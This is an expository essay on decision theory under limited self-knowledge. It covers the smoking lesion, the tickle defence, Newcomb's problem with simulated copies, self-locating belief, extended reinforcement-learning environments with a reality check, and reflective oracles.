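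Yudkowsky criticises a kind of modesty in which people give their own judgement no special weight because many cranks also consider themselves exceptional. He objects that this discards relevant evidence, such as which methods a person uses and how well they have worked. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent AI system would have to conclude that it was a deluded psychiatric patient, because most of those who have believed themselves vastly more intelligent than other people were wrong. He thinks a crank could misuse any rule of reasoning.

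He does think people should sometimes defer. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a session and see what happened. The script failed. He had heard her reasons beforehand and still judged that he was more likely to be right, so he concluded from the failure that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

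This method depends on results coming back in time, and on the flaws leaving enough of the reasoning intact to interpret those results. The trading program gets a result every Friday, but Christensen's pilot has to decide about the fuel before any result is available, and with judgment that may be impaired. The pilot would be safer relying on a rule adopted on the ground, such as never extending a flight based on a calculation made above 10,000 feet.

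## Deciding without knowing one's own desires or beliefs

Christensen's pilot has reason to doubt a calculation, but an agent can also be unsure what it wants or believes. Its choices may then be evidence about its desires or beliefs. This possibility is central to the smoking lesion, a standard test case for the evidential and causal formulas.

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both lung cancer and a wish to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who would enjoy smoking, with or without the lesion, has to decide whether to smoke. The reference page *Smoking Lesion* calls the problem needlessly confusing and recommends an equivalent one about toxoplasmosis, but most of the literature uses the original.

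Suppose that half of all people have the lesion. The wish is present in 90% of those with the lesion and 10% of those without it. Of those with the wish, 80% smoke, and of the rest, 20% do. Then

P(smoke | lesion) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(smoke | no lesion) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Because half of all people have the lesion, P(lesion | smoke) is also 0.74 and P(lesion | not smoke) is also 0.26.

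Suppose smoking is worth 10 to the person deciding, cancer is worth −100, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Smoking is then worth 10 − 74 = −64 by the evidential formula and refusing is worth −26, so the person should refuse. The causal formula uses a probability of 0.5 for the lesion whatever the person does, which makes smoking worth −40 and refusing −50, so the person should smoke. The evidential answer looks like a mistake, because refusing cannot remove a lesion.

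### The tickle defence

The evidential calculation leaves out something the person may know, which is whether they have the wish. Among people with the wish, 90% have the lesion. Since 80% of them smoke whether or not they have it, smoking gives no further information:

P(lesion | wish and smoke) = P(lesion | wish and not smoke) = 0.9

For someone who notices the wish, smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80 and refusing is worth −90. The evidential formula now recommends smoking too, because the wish is already evidence of the bad outcome and the act adds no further evidence.

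Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits this argument to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. Philosophers call it the tickle defence, likening the wish to a tickle that the person feels before acting. If it works in general, evidentialists can reach the same answer as causal decision theory in such cases without using the concept of causation. That would appeal to anyone who agrees with Bertrand Russell, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that philosophers should stop using the word "cause".

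An obvious objection is that people don't always notice their motives. Suppose introspection gives the right answer about the wish only some of the time, and that smoking depends on the wish itself and not on what introspection reports. For someone who seems to find the wish in themselves, the probabilities are:

| Accuracy of introspection | P(lesion), if they smoke | P(lesion), if they refuse | Difference |
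|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

With these utilities, the evidential formula recommends smoking only if the difference is below 0.1. The defence therefore still works if introspection is slightly inaccurate, but 95% accuracy is not enough here, and a greater fear of cancer would require even higher accuracy.

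The lesion might also affect the choice by a route other than the wish. If it weakens self-control, for instance, perhaps 90% of people with both the wish and the lesion smoke, but only 70% of people with the wish alone. Smoking then raises the probability of the lesion to 0.92 and refusing lowers it to 0.75, even for someone who is certain they have the wish. A defender can reply that the person may also notice their weak self-control and take it into account in the same way. But this reply fails for a cause that acts unnoticed at the last moment.

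### Robots that do not know what they want

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an essay by Demski, raises the different objection that the original story is inconsistent. If people who follow the evidential formula never smoke, the lesion cannot make them more likely to smoke, and statistics about people who decide in other ways need not apply to them. As a steelman, the strongest version of an argument that one can construct, Demski describes a population of robots in which the correlation arises even though they all follow the evidential formula.

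Each robot has two parts. One part holds its beliefs about the world and has no information about what the robot wants. The other combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to choose an act. The robots cannot read their own source code, and the part with the beliefs has no access to the other part's calculations. A robot can therefore learn about its desires only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

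Half of the robots love smoking and half do not. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether it smokes or not. Each robot knows all this, but not its own type. The utilities are:

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoke-lover smokes** | −90 | 10 |
| **Smoke-lover refuses** | −100 | 0 |
| **Other robot smokes** | −101 | −1 |
| **Other robot refuses** | −100 | 0 |

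Every robot also has a small probability, ε, of smoking at random. If robots smoked only by chance, smoking would not be evidence of anything, so the smoke-lovers would smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked and the others did so only by chance, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being on the list, so the smoke-lovers would refuse. They therefore smoke at a rate between these extremes, slightly more often than they would by chance.

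A commenter on the essay calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots, with probability 1.5ε. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. Refusing is also worth −50, because half of the robots that refuse are on the list. If ε is 1%, then 98.5% of smoke-lovers give up a pleasure that would not have changed their fate. Smoke-lovers that follow the causal formula value smoking at −40 and refusing at −50, so they smoke.

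The result depends on the mix of robots. If 95% of them are smoke-lovers, refusing to smoke is hardly more reassuring than smoking, and smoke-lovers that follow the evidential formula smoke about 53% of the time. Demski thinks that letting each robot commit to a policy when it is created would not help, because even then it would not be choosing from a position of greater ignorance.

Demski grants that this is a bad way to design an agent, but thinks it is a realistic extrapolation from current AI systems and a fair model of one aspect of human ignorance. He also suggests that the causal formula might do better here because it leaves out some correlations that the evidential formula wrongly counts as reasons to act when an agent cannot take every input to its decision into account. If the agent could, the two formulas would agree.

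Johannes Treutlein replied in a comment with a case in which ignoring them leads to a worse outcome. The hunter is the same and the robots are as ignorant as before, but smoking now makes a smoke-lover happy and then terribly sick. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy before it gets sick and −90 to one that survives. It is worth −100 to every other robot, and refusing is worth 0 to all of them. Only a smoke-lover could have a reason to smoke, so a smoke-lover that follows the evidential formula concludes that if it smokes, it is on the list, and it smokes for a gain of 10. One that follows the causal formula gives itself only a 50% chance of being on the list, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refuses. It would have gained 10 by smoking, because every smoke-lover is on the list.

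Another commenter defended the causal answer by changing the story. A magic sword helps good people do heroic things and gives evil people extreme itching for life. Someone who has no idea whether they are good or evil should surely leave it alone. A person might notice a warm feeling when they imagine wielding the sword, which an evil person would not have, but the robots cannot get this kind of extra evidence. Demski considered Treutlein's case an excellent example. He proposed a rule that compares each act with its alternative, using the beliefs that the act would support. He gave up the claim that this rule solved both cases when Treutlein showed that it could still favour refusing.

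Treutlein thinks the evidential robots go wrong by mixing two points of view. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but still counts the pleasure of smoking there. To be consistent, it could value each possibility by the desires it would have in it. Both types would then make the same calculation and the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of either type. In Demski's original case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refusing −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it. The correction removes the misleading evidence, but also stops each robot from acting on its own desires.

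More natural agents for which the formulas disagree in this way are hard to find. One commenter suggested an agent that can calculate whether a risky mission will succeed before attempting it. If it normally attempts missions only after a favourable calculation, it might take the attempt as evidence of success and skip the calculation. Demski answered that the agent knows it has not done the calculation, and that the evidential formula takes this into account. The commenter then concluded that the example mainly showed how badly designed an agent must be for the formulas to differ.

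### Acting on facts about oneself that one does not know

Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, would change both formulas. Following Williamson, they call a condition luminous if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. They argue that an agent's credences, utilities and options, which together make up its decision situation, are not luminous. For example, nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

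Following expected utility theory can lead an agent who is unsure of her own decision situation to take a bet she cannot win. Suppose Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so under expected utility theory she should take it. But her credence in rain is in fact 1/2, so she is bound to lose $1. Under Isaacs and Levinstein's proposed principle of Anti-Futility, a rational agent never chooses an act that must turn out worse than an alternative, given the agent's actual decision situation.

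To satisfy it, they replace the agent's credences with its credences conditional on D, the claim that its decision situation is what it actually is. In the simple case where acts neither affect nor indicate the state of the world, the formula becomes:

Self-confident expected utility of A = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | D) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Causal and evidential decision theory each have a "self-confident" version of this kind. An agent can use either without knowing D. A designer who cannot make a robot certain of its own credences can still write a decision procedure that reads them from memory and calculates as if the robot were certain. Jane's self-confident counterpart, for the purpose of choosing, gives probability 1 to having a credence of 1/2 and declines the bet.

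The change also protects Jane from a set of bets that would cost her money whatever her credence was. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and in both cases she thinks each value equally likely, independently of the weather. A bookmaker offers two bets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. If her credence is high, she values the first bet at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 cents, and buys it, but it pays only if her credence is low. If her credence is low, she values the second bet at 30 cents and buys it, but it pays only if her credence is high. In each case she values the other bet at 20 cents and declines it, so she always loses 25 cents. A self-confident Jane calculates as if she were certain of her credence, so she declines the bet that cannot win and buys the other, which she values at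 40 cents.

Isaacs and Levinstein connect this weakness with a lack of total trust in oneself, as Dorst and colleagues define total trust. When Jane's credence in rain is low, learning that her credence was at least 0.6 would leave her only 40% confident of rain. An ordinary expected utility maximizer avoids such losses only if she totally trusts herself.

Isaacs and Levinstein also support the new formula with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. It shows that when acts neither affect nor indicate the state of the world, deciding with credences conditional on the true answer to some question has at least as high an expected value, by the original credences, as deciding with the original credences. People usually read this as a proof that free information never hurts, but the theorem does not require the agent to learn anything. However, someone unsure which credences she has need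 not expect the same of "my credences, whatever they are". The theorem also does not cover cases like the smoking lesion, in which acts are evidence about the state of the world. For those cases, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the conditional credences are at least as accurate by the agent's own estimate, so they cannot be worse for making decisions. An evidentialist can reject that step without contradicting Good's theorem.

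### What a self-confident agent can work out

An agent that does not know its decision situation can sometimes still tell what the self-confident formula recommends by considering each possibility separately. Susan would rather smoke any cigarette than none, and someone offers her a Camel. She doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She believes that one of these preferences goes with a condition that causes cancer, but she doesn't know which one she believes it is. In fact, she prefers Camels and associates that preference with the condition. Smoking the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so the ordinary evidential formula recommends refusing, but she doesn't know her own mind well enough to work this out. The self-confident formula takes her actual preference as given, so smoking can't be evidence about it. She can therefore conclude, without finding out which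 brand she prefers, that she should smoke.

This is close to a tickle defence that doesn't require people to notice their own desires. If the wish in the smoking lesion is part of a person's utility function, the self-confident evidential formula uses a probability of 0.9 for the lesion whether or not the person has noticed the wish. The formula would also give the better result in both robot cases. Each smoke-lover would calculate as if it were certain to be on the hunter's list. It would then value smoking at −90 and not smoking at −100 in Demski's case, and at 10 and 0 in Treutlein's, so it would smoke in both. The self-confident causal formula gives the same answers. Neither formula helps with a lesion that acts through something outside the agent's credences, utilities and options, such as a sudden failure of self-control.

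The formula can also use facts about which options are available. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C but wrongly believes that only A and B are available. It thinks A is better if there are two options and B is better if there are three. Ordinary theory recommends A, but the self-confident version recommends B because C is in fact available.

The drawback is that agents may find their own behaviour inexplicable. A self-confident agent would stake her life against a nickel that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in. She may expect to die, and she would not understand why she accepted the bet. The philosopher Frank Jackson holds that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind in some way, but she could not reason her way to this bet.

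Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory also fails to guide such agents. Someone who has no idea how confident she is of rain can't use expected utility theory to decide whether to take an even bet on it. They compare anyone uncertain of her decision situation to a sleepwalker, and ask why she shouldn't at least be one who takes winning bets. This is persuasive when the ignorance is severe. But a person who knows her credence to within a few percentage points can usually follow the ordinary formula, while the self-confident formula may require her to stake everything on a digit of her credence that she can't detect. The proposal is therefore easier to accept as advice for someone designing an agent than for a person who has to decide.

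If an agent's credences are just a way of describing its choices, then an agent that bets on a claim at any odds is certain of it, and the agents in these examples cannot exist. Isaacs and Levinstein respond with a different mathematical account of how choices and comparisons of likelihood determine an agent's credences. They add that an agent's options are not just a way of describing its choices, so the agent can still be wrong about what its options are.

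### Whether critical reasoning requires self-knowledge

Some philosophers would deny that an agent as ignorant of itself as Demski's robots could be rational. Sydney Shoemaker calls a creature "self-blind" if it has concepts such as belief and pain but cannot recognise its own mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that no rational creature could be self-blind, because it would be liable to think "it is snowing, but I do not believe that it is". It also could not tell others what it believed, so it could not cooperate with them, and it would watch itself take an aspirin without realising that it was in pain. Shoemaker concludes that for a rational creature, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it.

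Tyler Burge starts from the premise that a rational agent is obliged to keep its beliefs consistent and in line with the evidence. To do this, it must rely on its judgements about which beliefs it has, so it must be entitled to rely on them.

Kaplan and Schubert's list-keeping machine is a problem for at least part of this argument. It restores consistency by comparing sentences about ships and weather, and needs no sentence of the form "I believe that the ship left on Monday". Burge could reply that the machine is not responsible for its beliefs and does not assess its reasons. But then the argument applies only to reasoning that is more demanding than detecting and removing contradictions. The philosophers Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam raise a similar objection to views like Shoemaker's. If rationality guarantees self-knowledge, they argue, then rationality may be too demanding a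 standard for people to meet.

Some criticism of one's own reasoning does require self-knowledge. The trading program could not discover that only 70% of the claims it gave 90% credence came true unless it had a record of which claims those were. The record can be useful even if it contains mistakes and doesn't cover everything the program believes.

People may have to work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's. Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She cannot tell from the words alone whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming, so she imagines holding a newborn and notices how she feels. Peter Carruthers argues that people detect their own mental states with the same system they use for others', which evolved for social purposes and works from sensory information. If he is right,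 self-knowledge relies on interpretation and can fail in the same ways as other interpretation. This does not refute Shoemaker's argument that a rational creature must be able to know its own mind, because, as Amy Kind has pointed out, such arguments do not settle how it does so.

Asking oneself a question can also change the answer. Gareth Evans observed that people answer "Do you think there will be a third world war?" by thinking about world politics, not by looking inward. This may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. The trading program faces the same risk if it asks a copy of itself, "Do you believe the ship will dock on time?" and the copy works out an answer on the spot.

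It is hard to measure how often introspection fails, since the only direct check on many reports is more introspection. After the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel analysed a set of introspective reports together, Hurlburt was still optimistic about their reliability and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments concern whether people know what causes their choices, not whether they know their current beliefs. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the tickle defence, which requires a person to know what is influencing the choice, than against Burge, whose reasoner has to know its beliefs.

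## Whether the copy knows that it is a copy

An agent may know its own desires and beliefs without knowing which run of its program it is. This creates a dilemma for the trading program when it starts a copy of itself to test an argument. A copy that believes it is the original is wrong about its situation, but a copy that knows it is a simulation might sign a contract that the original would refuse, because a simulated signature has no consequences.

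The program can avoid both problems by giving the two runs the same true information: there are two of them, and only one can sign a binding contract. Neither run then has a false belief, and a deterministic program will do the same thing in both. But the original run is now unsure whether it is the original, which can change what it does. Philosophers have studied this effect mainly in Newcomb's problem.

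### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The contents can no longer change, and the agent knows all this.

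Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whatever the agent does. Under the evidential formula, taking one box is worth R × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better whenever R is above 0.5005. The causal formula holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

The causal argument assumes that the choice comes too late to affect the prediction. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, this is false for the simulated agent, whose choice determines what goes in the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and that wants the real agent to have the money. Taking one box gains $1 million if it is the simulation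 and loses $1,000 if it is real, for an average gain of $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, which present technology cannot do. On a functionalist view, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and have experiences just like the real person's. Someone facing such a predictor could not tell whether they were the person or the simulation, and Neal concludes that they should take one box on either formula. A less accurate predictor could rely on statistical patterns, using facts such as a person's age and grades. There would then be no simulation, and Neal thinks the person should take both boxes.

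### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues apply the simulation argument to a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. An agent choosing a policy in advance would compare

One box: 0.75 × 1,000,000 = 750,000

Both boxes: 0.25 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 251,000

To model this accuracy, they suppose that the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 1/2, without examining the agent. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent that takes one box therefore finds the opaque box full with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75, and an agent that takes both finds it full with probability 0.25.

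The agent decides once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so it could be in any of three situations:

| Situation | Credence | Effect of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent, coin landed heads | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Real agent, coin landed tails | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated agent, coin landed tails | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking one box has an expected gain of about $333,000 from the possibility of being simulated and an expected loss of about $667 from the possibility of being real, so the causal formula recommends taking one box.

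The credences come from a rule called Generalised Thirding. An agent's credence in being in a given situation is the expected number of its runs in that situation, divided by the expected number of its runs in all situations. Here, the expected number of runs in each situation is 1/2. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first time. "Thirders" hold that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" hold that it should stay at 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake at least once.

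In the 75% case, a halfer gives a credence of 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to being the simulation. The halfer also takes one box, with an expected gain of $250,000 and an expected loss of $750. But halfers and thirders can choose differently if the transparent box contains more money. If it contains $400,000, one box is still the better policy in advance, worth $750,000 compared with $650,000 for both. For a thirder, taking one box has an expected gain of $333,333 and an expected loss of $266,667, so the thirder takes one box. For a halfer, the gain is $250,000 and the loss is $300,000, so the halfer takes both. The thirder takes one box whenever the transparent box contains less than $500,000, which is exactly when one box is the better policy in advance.

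These calculations assume that a simulated agent wants the real agent to have the money. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which defends taking one box on similar grounds, states this assumption and acknowledges that the theory may fail without it. An agent that wants money only for whichever run it is gains nothing from filling the real box if it is the simulation. Its choice then matters to it only if it is real, so it takes both boxes. The post adds that a designer would probably want to build in concern for the real payoff. For the trading program, it would be enough to define utility as the balance of a particular bank account rather than as "money that I receive".

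A commenter objected that causal decision theory cannot allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. The post's author replied that the simulated agent chooses first, the predictor then fills the box or leaves it empty, and the real agent chooses last. Every cause comes before its effect. The agent does not know which of the two choices it is making, but causal decision theory can handle that uncertainty. Neal, also replying to the post, compared the agent to someone who knows they are descended from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

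Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent should perhaps think it might be the prediction even if the predictor runs no literal simulation, because something that will behave exactly as the agent does may count as a copy of it. This is harder to accept, because someone who knows that the predictor looked only at their age and grades also knows that the prediction didn't involve anything that reasons as they do.

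### Where the method works and where it fails

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that when only exact copies depend on the agent's policy, a thirder using the causal formula can stick to any policy that is best in advance. An agent that expects to follow such a policy will find that no other action looks better. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to others who resemble the agent less closely.

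One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice and forgets the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. The twins think alike, so if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

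F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns a credence of 6/7 to being a simulation.

Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which gives her an average payoff of about 2.19. She can stick to this policy, but she can also stick to always defecting, which gives her 2.08, or to cooperating with probability 0.36, which gives her 1.68, the lowest payoff of any policy. The method therefore permits all three policies, not only the best one.

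An exact simulation model like this exists only if F can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. If F is continuous, models with more and more simulations can approximate it, and their best policies approach the best policies for F. If F is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small changes to its policy, and it can still stick to the best policy.

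The method can fail if F jumps, so that a tiny change in the agent's policy causes a large change in someone else's. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, every rule for self-locating belief that meets some modest conditions fails. The rule must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur. The agent must also believe that choosing an action makes such a copy more likely to choose it too.

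Their method also requires the agent and its copies to randomize independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for either of two boxes or buy neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulated agent did not choose, or in a random box if it chose neither. If the two runs randomize independently, picking a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If they cannot randomize independently, they always pick the same box, so buying always loses $1 and the best policy is to buy neither. But the causal formula still recommends buying a box, because whatever the real agent expects the simulation to have done, at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. The trading program and its copy cannot randomize independently if they are deterministic and receive the same inputs.

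Another problem arises when the runs can observe different things. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look at her feet and rule out being in her sister's position. The causal formula then recommends defecting, although her sister's choice still depends on hers. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give credence to being in situations that do not match what it sees. The formula then recommends the best policy again, but this credence is less like a belief about where the agent is and more like a weight that leads it to choose well.

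### Environments that simulate the agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Its environment is usually a function that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next observation and reward. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an "extended environment" as one that also takes the agent itself as an input. Such an environment can run the agent on any history, including one that never happened, and base the reward on what the agent would do. The definition covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which taking one box is the best strategy.

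In the Tempting Button environment, a button appears on a random 25% of turns. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment adds a button to the latest observation and simulates the agent on the altered history. The real agent gets −1 if the simulated agent pushes the button and 1 if it does not. An agent that always pushes the button therefore averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never does averages 0.5.

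An agent that sees a button could use Generalised Thirding to decide whether to push it. The agent sees a button in exactly one run per turn, and that run is real on 25% of turns and simulated on 75%. Pushing the button raises the real agent's reward by 2 if the run is real and lowers it by 2 if the run is simulated. The expected effect of pushing is therefore 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, so the agent should not push the button.

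Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms that do not reason in this way: Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and three algorithms based on neural networks, DQN, A2C and PPO. After 100,000 turns, all four had negative average rewards, from −0.24 for PPO to −0.50 for A2C. Pushing a visible button always brings an immediate reward, and nothing in the agent's real history shows that its punishments on other turns are related to buttons.

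Another environment rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. It simulates the agent on a history in which every past reward is 0, then gives the real agent a reward of 1 if its latest action matches the simulated agent's, and −1 if not. This is close to a paradox, because an agent that works out the pattern will start ignoring rewards in order to be rewarded.

A simulation's answer may be wrong if running the simulation affects the original. For example, an agent that writes to a file can influence another run that reads it. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, point out a less obvious risk. They propose training a video-game guard to ignore certain players by running the guard on a view without the player and penalizing it if it acts differently in the real game. If the guard's choices depend on a stream of pseudo-random numbers, the real decision uses one number and the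 simulated decision gets the next. The two decisions may then differ even if the guard has ignored the player. To prevent this, the simulation must not advance the stream.

### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also propose modifying an agent by adding what they call a "reality check". Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in the history it has received. If so, it acts normally. If not, it keeps repeating the action it would take at the very start, whatever happens afterwards.

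A deterministic agent with a reality check provably never fails the check in its real history, because it took the actions in that history. Adding the check therefore makes no difference in an ordinary environment. Only a simulated run can fail the check, so an agent that fails it can conclude that its run is hypothetical.

In the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, the simulated agent will probably find an action that it would not have taken if all its rewards had been 0. It then repeats its first action for the rest of the simulation. The real agent is now rewarded for that action and punished for every other, a simple rule that an ordinary learning algorithm can easily discover.

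The team tested how much this helps in general on 25 extended environments and an "opposite" of each, in which all rewards change sign. With the opposites included, an agent that ignores its environment scores 0.

| Learning algorithm | Score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

All four agents improved with the reality check, which supports the team's conjecture that it helps most agents designed for ordinary environments. The improvement is weaker evidence that the scores measure self-reflection, as the team intended them to. The highest score, 0.76, went to a very simple agent that takes the first action that has never brought a punishment after the same observation. Adding the reality check lowered its score to 0.71. Alexander and colleagues attribute this agent's success to the library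 being unsophisticated. They also acknowledge that someone could build environments that punish an agent for freezing, but they consider such environments contrived.

The check detects only histories that contain actions the agent would not have taken. In Tempting Button, the simulated history differs from the real one only in its latest observation, so every recorded action is genuine. The simulated agent passes the check and cannot tell that it is hypothetical. A copy that freezes would be of little use to the trading program, because the copy's purpose is to show what the original would do if the situation were real.

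### Copies that discover they are hypothetical

A copy might also infer that it is hypothetical from something it has just done. Gurkenglas raises this possibility in a comment on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant about agents that reason about their own actions. The example is an agent that will take $10 instead of $5 but needs to reason about taking the $5. Gurkenglas proposes giving every action at least an infinitesimal probability, ε, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An event with probability ε never happens, but the agent can still simulate it. The simulated agent might then notice that it has done something with probability ε and conclude that it is in a simulation. Gurkenglas thinks it should carry on as if the situation were real, to help the agent that is running the simulation.

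Suppose the trading program is considering a contract with an expected gain of $20 and simulates a copy of itself refusing it. After a real refusal, the program would spend the money on another contract with an expected gain of $25. If the copy realises that it is hypothetical and stops trading, the simulation will show no gain from refusing. The original will then sign the first contract and be $5 worse off on average. The simulation gives the right answer only if the copy goes on trading as the program would after a real refusal.

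If the program has a small but not infinitesimal probability of refusing, a copy that refuses cannot be certain that it is hypothetical. Suppose the program actually refuses one in a thousand such offers, and simulates a refusal once before every decision. There are then a thousand simulated refusals for each real one, so by Generalised Thirding, a run that has just refused should assign a credence of 1000/1001 to being simulated. If such runs stop trading because they think nothing is at stake, the occasional real one will lose money.

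Garrabrant replied that learning from simulated alternatives works only if the environment does not learn from them too. Otherwise, the environment might reward or punish the agent in one possible world for what the agent does in another, as extended environments do. In Tempting Button, if a simulated agent pushes the button because it would push a real one, it lowers the original's reward. The original would do better with a policy of never pushing.

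Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that an agent usually does not know whether its reasoning is really happening or is only hypothetical. Its decision may matter even if the reasoning is hypothetical, because a real agent may be predicting it and may act on the prediction. An agent therefore has reason to learn to reason well even in situations that may turn out to be impossible. This reason applies only to a copy that shares the original's aims. A copy that wanted money only for itself would have no reason to carry on as usual once it knew it was a simulation.

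## Predicting one's own actions without contradiction

A program that runs a copy of itself has to wait for the copy to finish before it learns anything. An agent that could predict its own actions directly would not have to wait, but learning the prediction could lead it to act differently. No ordinary program can predict all others, because another program can read the prediction about itself and do the opposite. Allowing the predictor to sometimes answer at random removes the contradiction.

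*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a predictor of this kind. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult as it runs, and it may answer questions that no program can. For example, a halting oracle reports whether a given ordinary program will ever halt. It doesn't help here because it cannot in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it.

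Each question consists of a machine M and a number p between 0 and 1. M can toss coins and consult the oracle. Suppose for now that it always halts and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle has to follow three rules:

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, it answers yes;
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

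M may use the oracle's answers, so the probability that M outputs 1 depends on them. The rules therefore set a condition that all the oracle's answers must jointly meet, instead of specifying each answer directly. This makes a reflective oracle a fixed point.

A machine can ask the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three cases.

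1. If 1 − x is above 0.5, the oracle must answer yes, so x = 1. But then 1 − x is 0, which is not above 0.5.
2. If 1 − x is below 0.5, the oracle must answer no, so x = 0. But then 1 − x is 1, which is not below 0.5.
3. If 1 − x is exactly 0.5, then x is also 0.5. The third rule allows this.

The only consistent answer is a random one, with yes and no equally likely. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that every reflective oracle must answer this question the same way. If the machine asks about p = 0.9 instead, the same reasoning gives x = 0.1, so the machine outputs 1 exactly 90% of the time.

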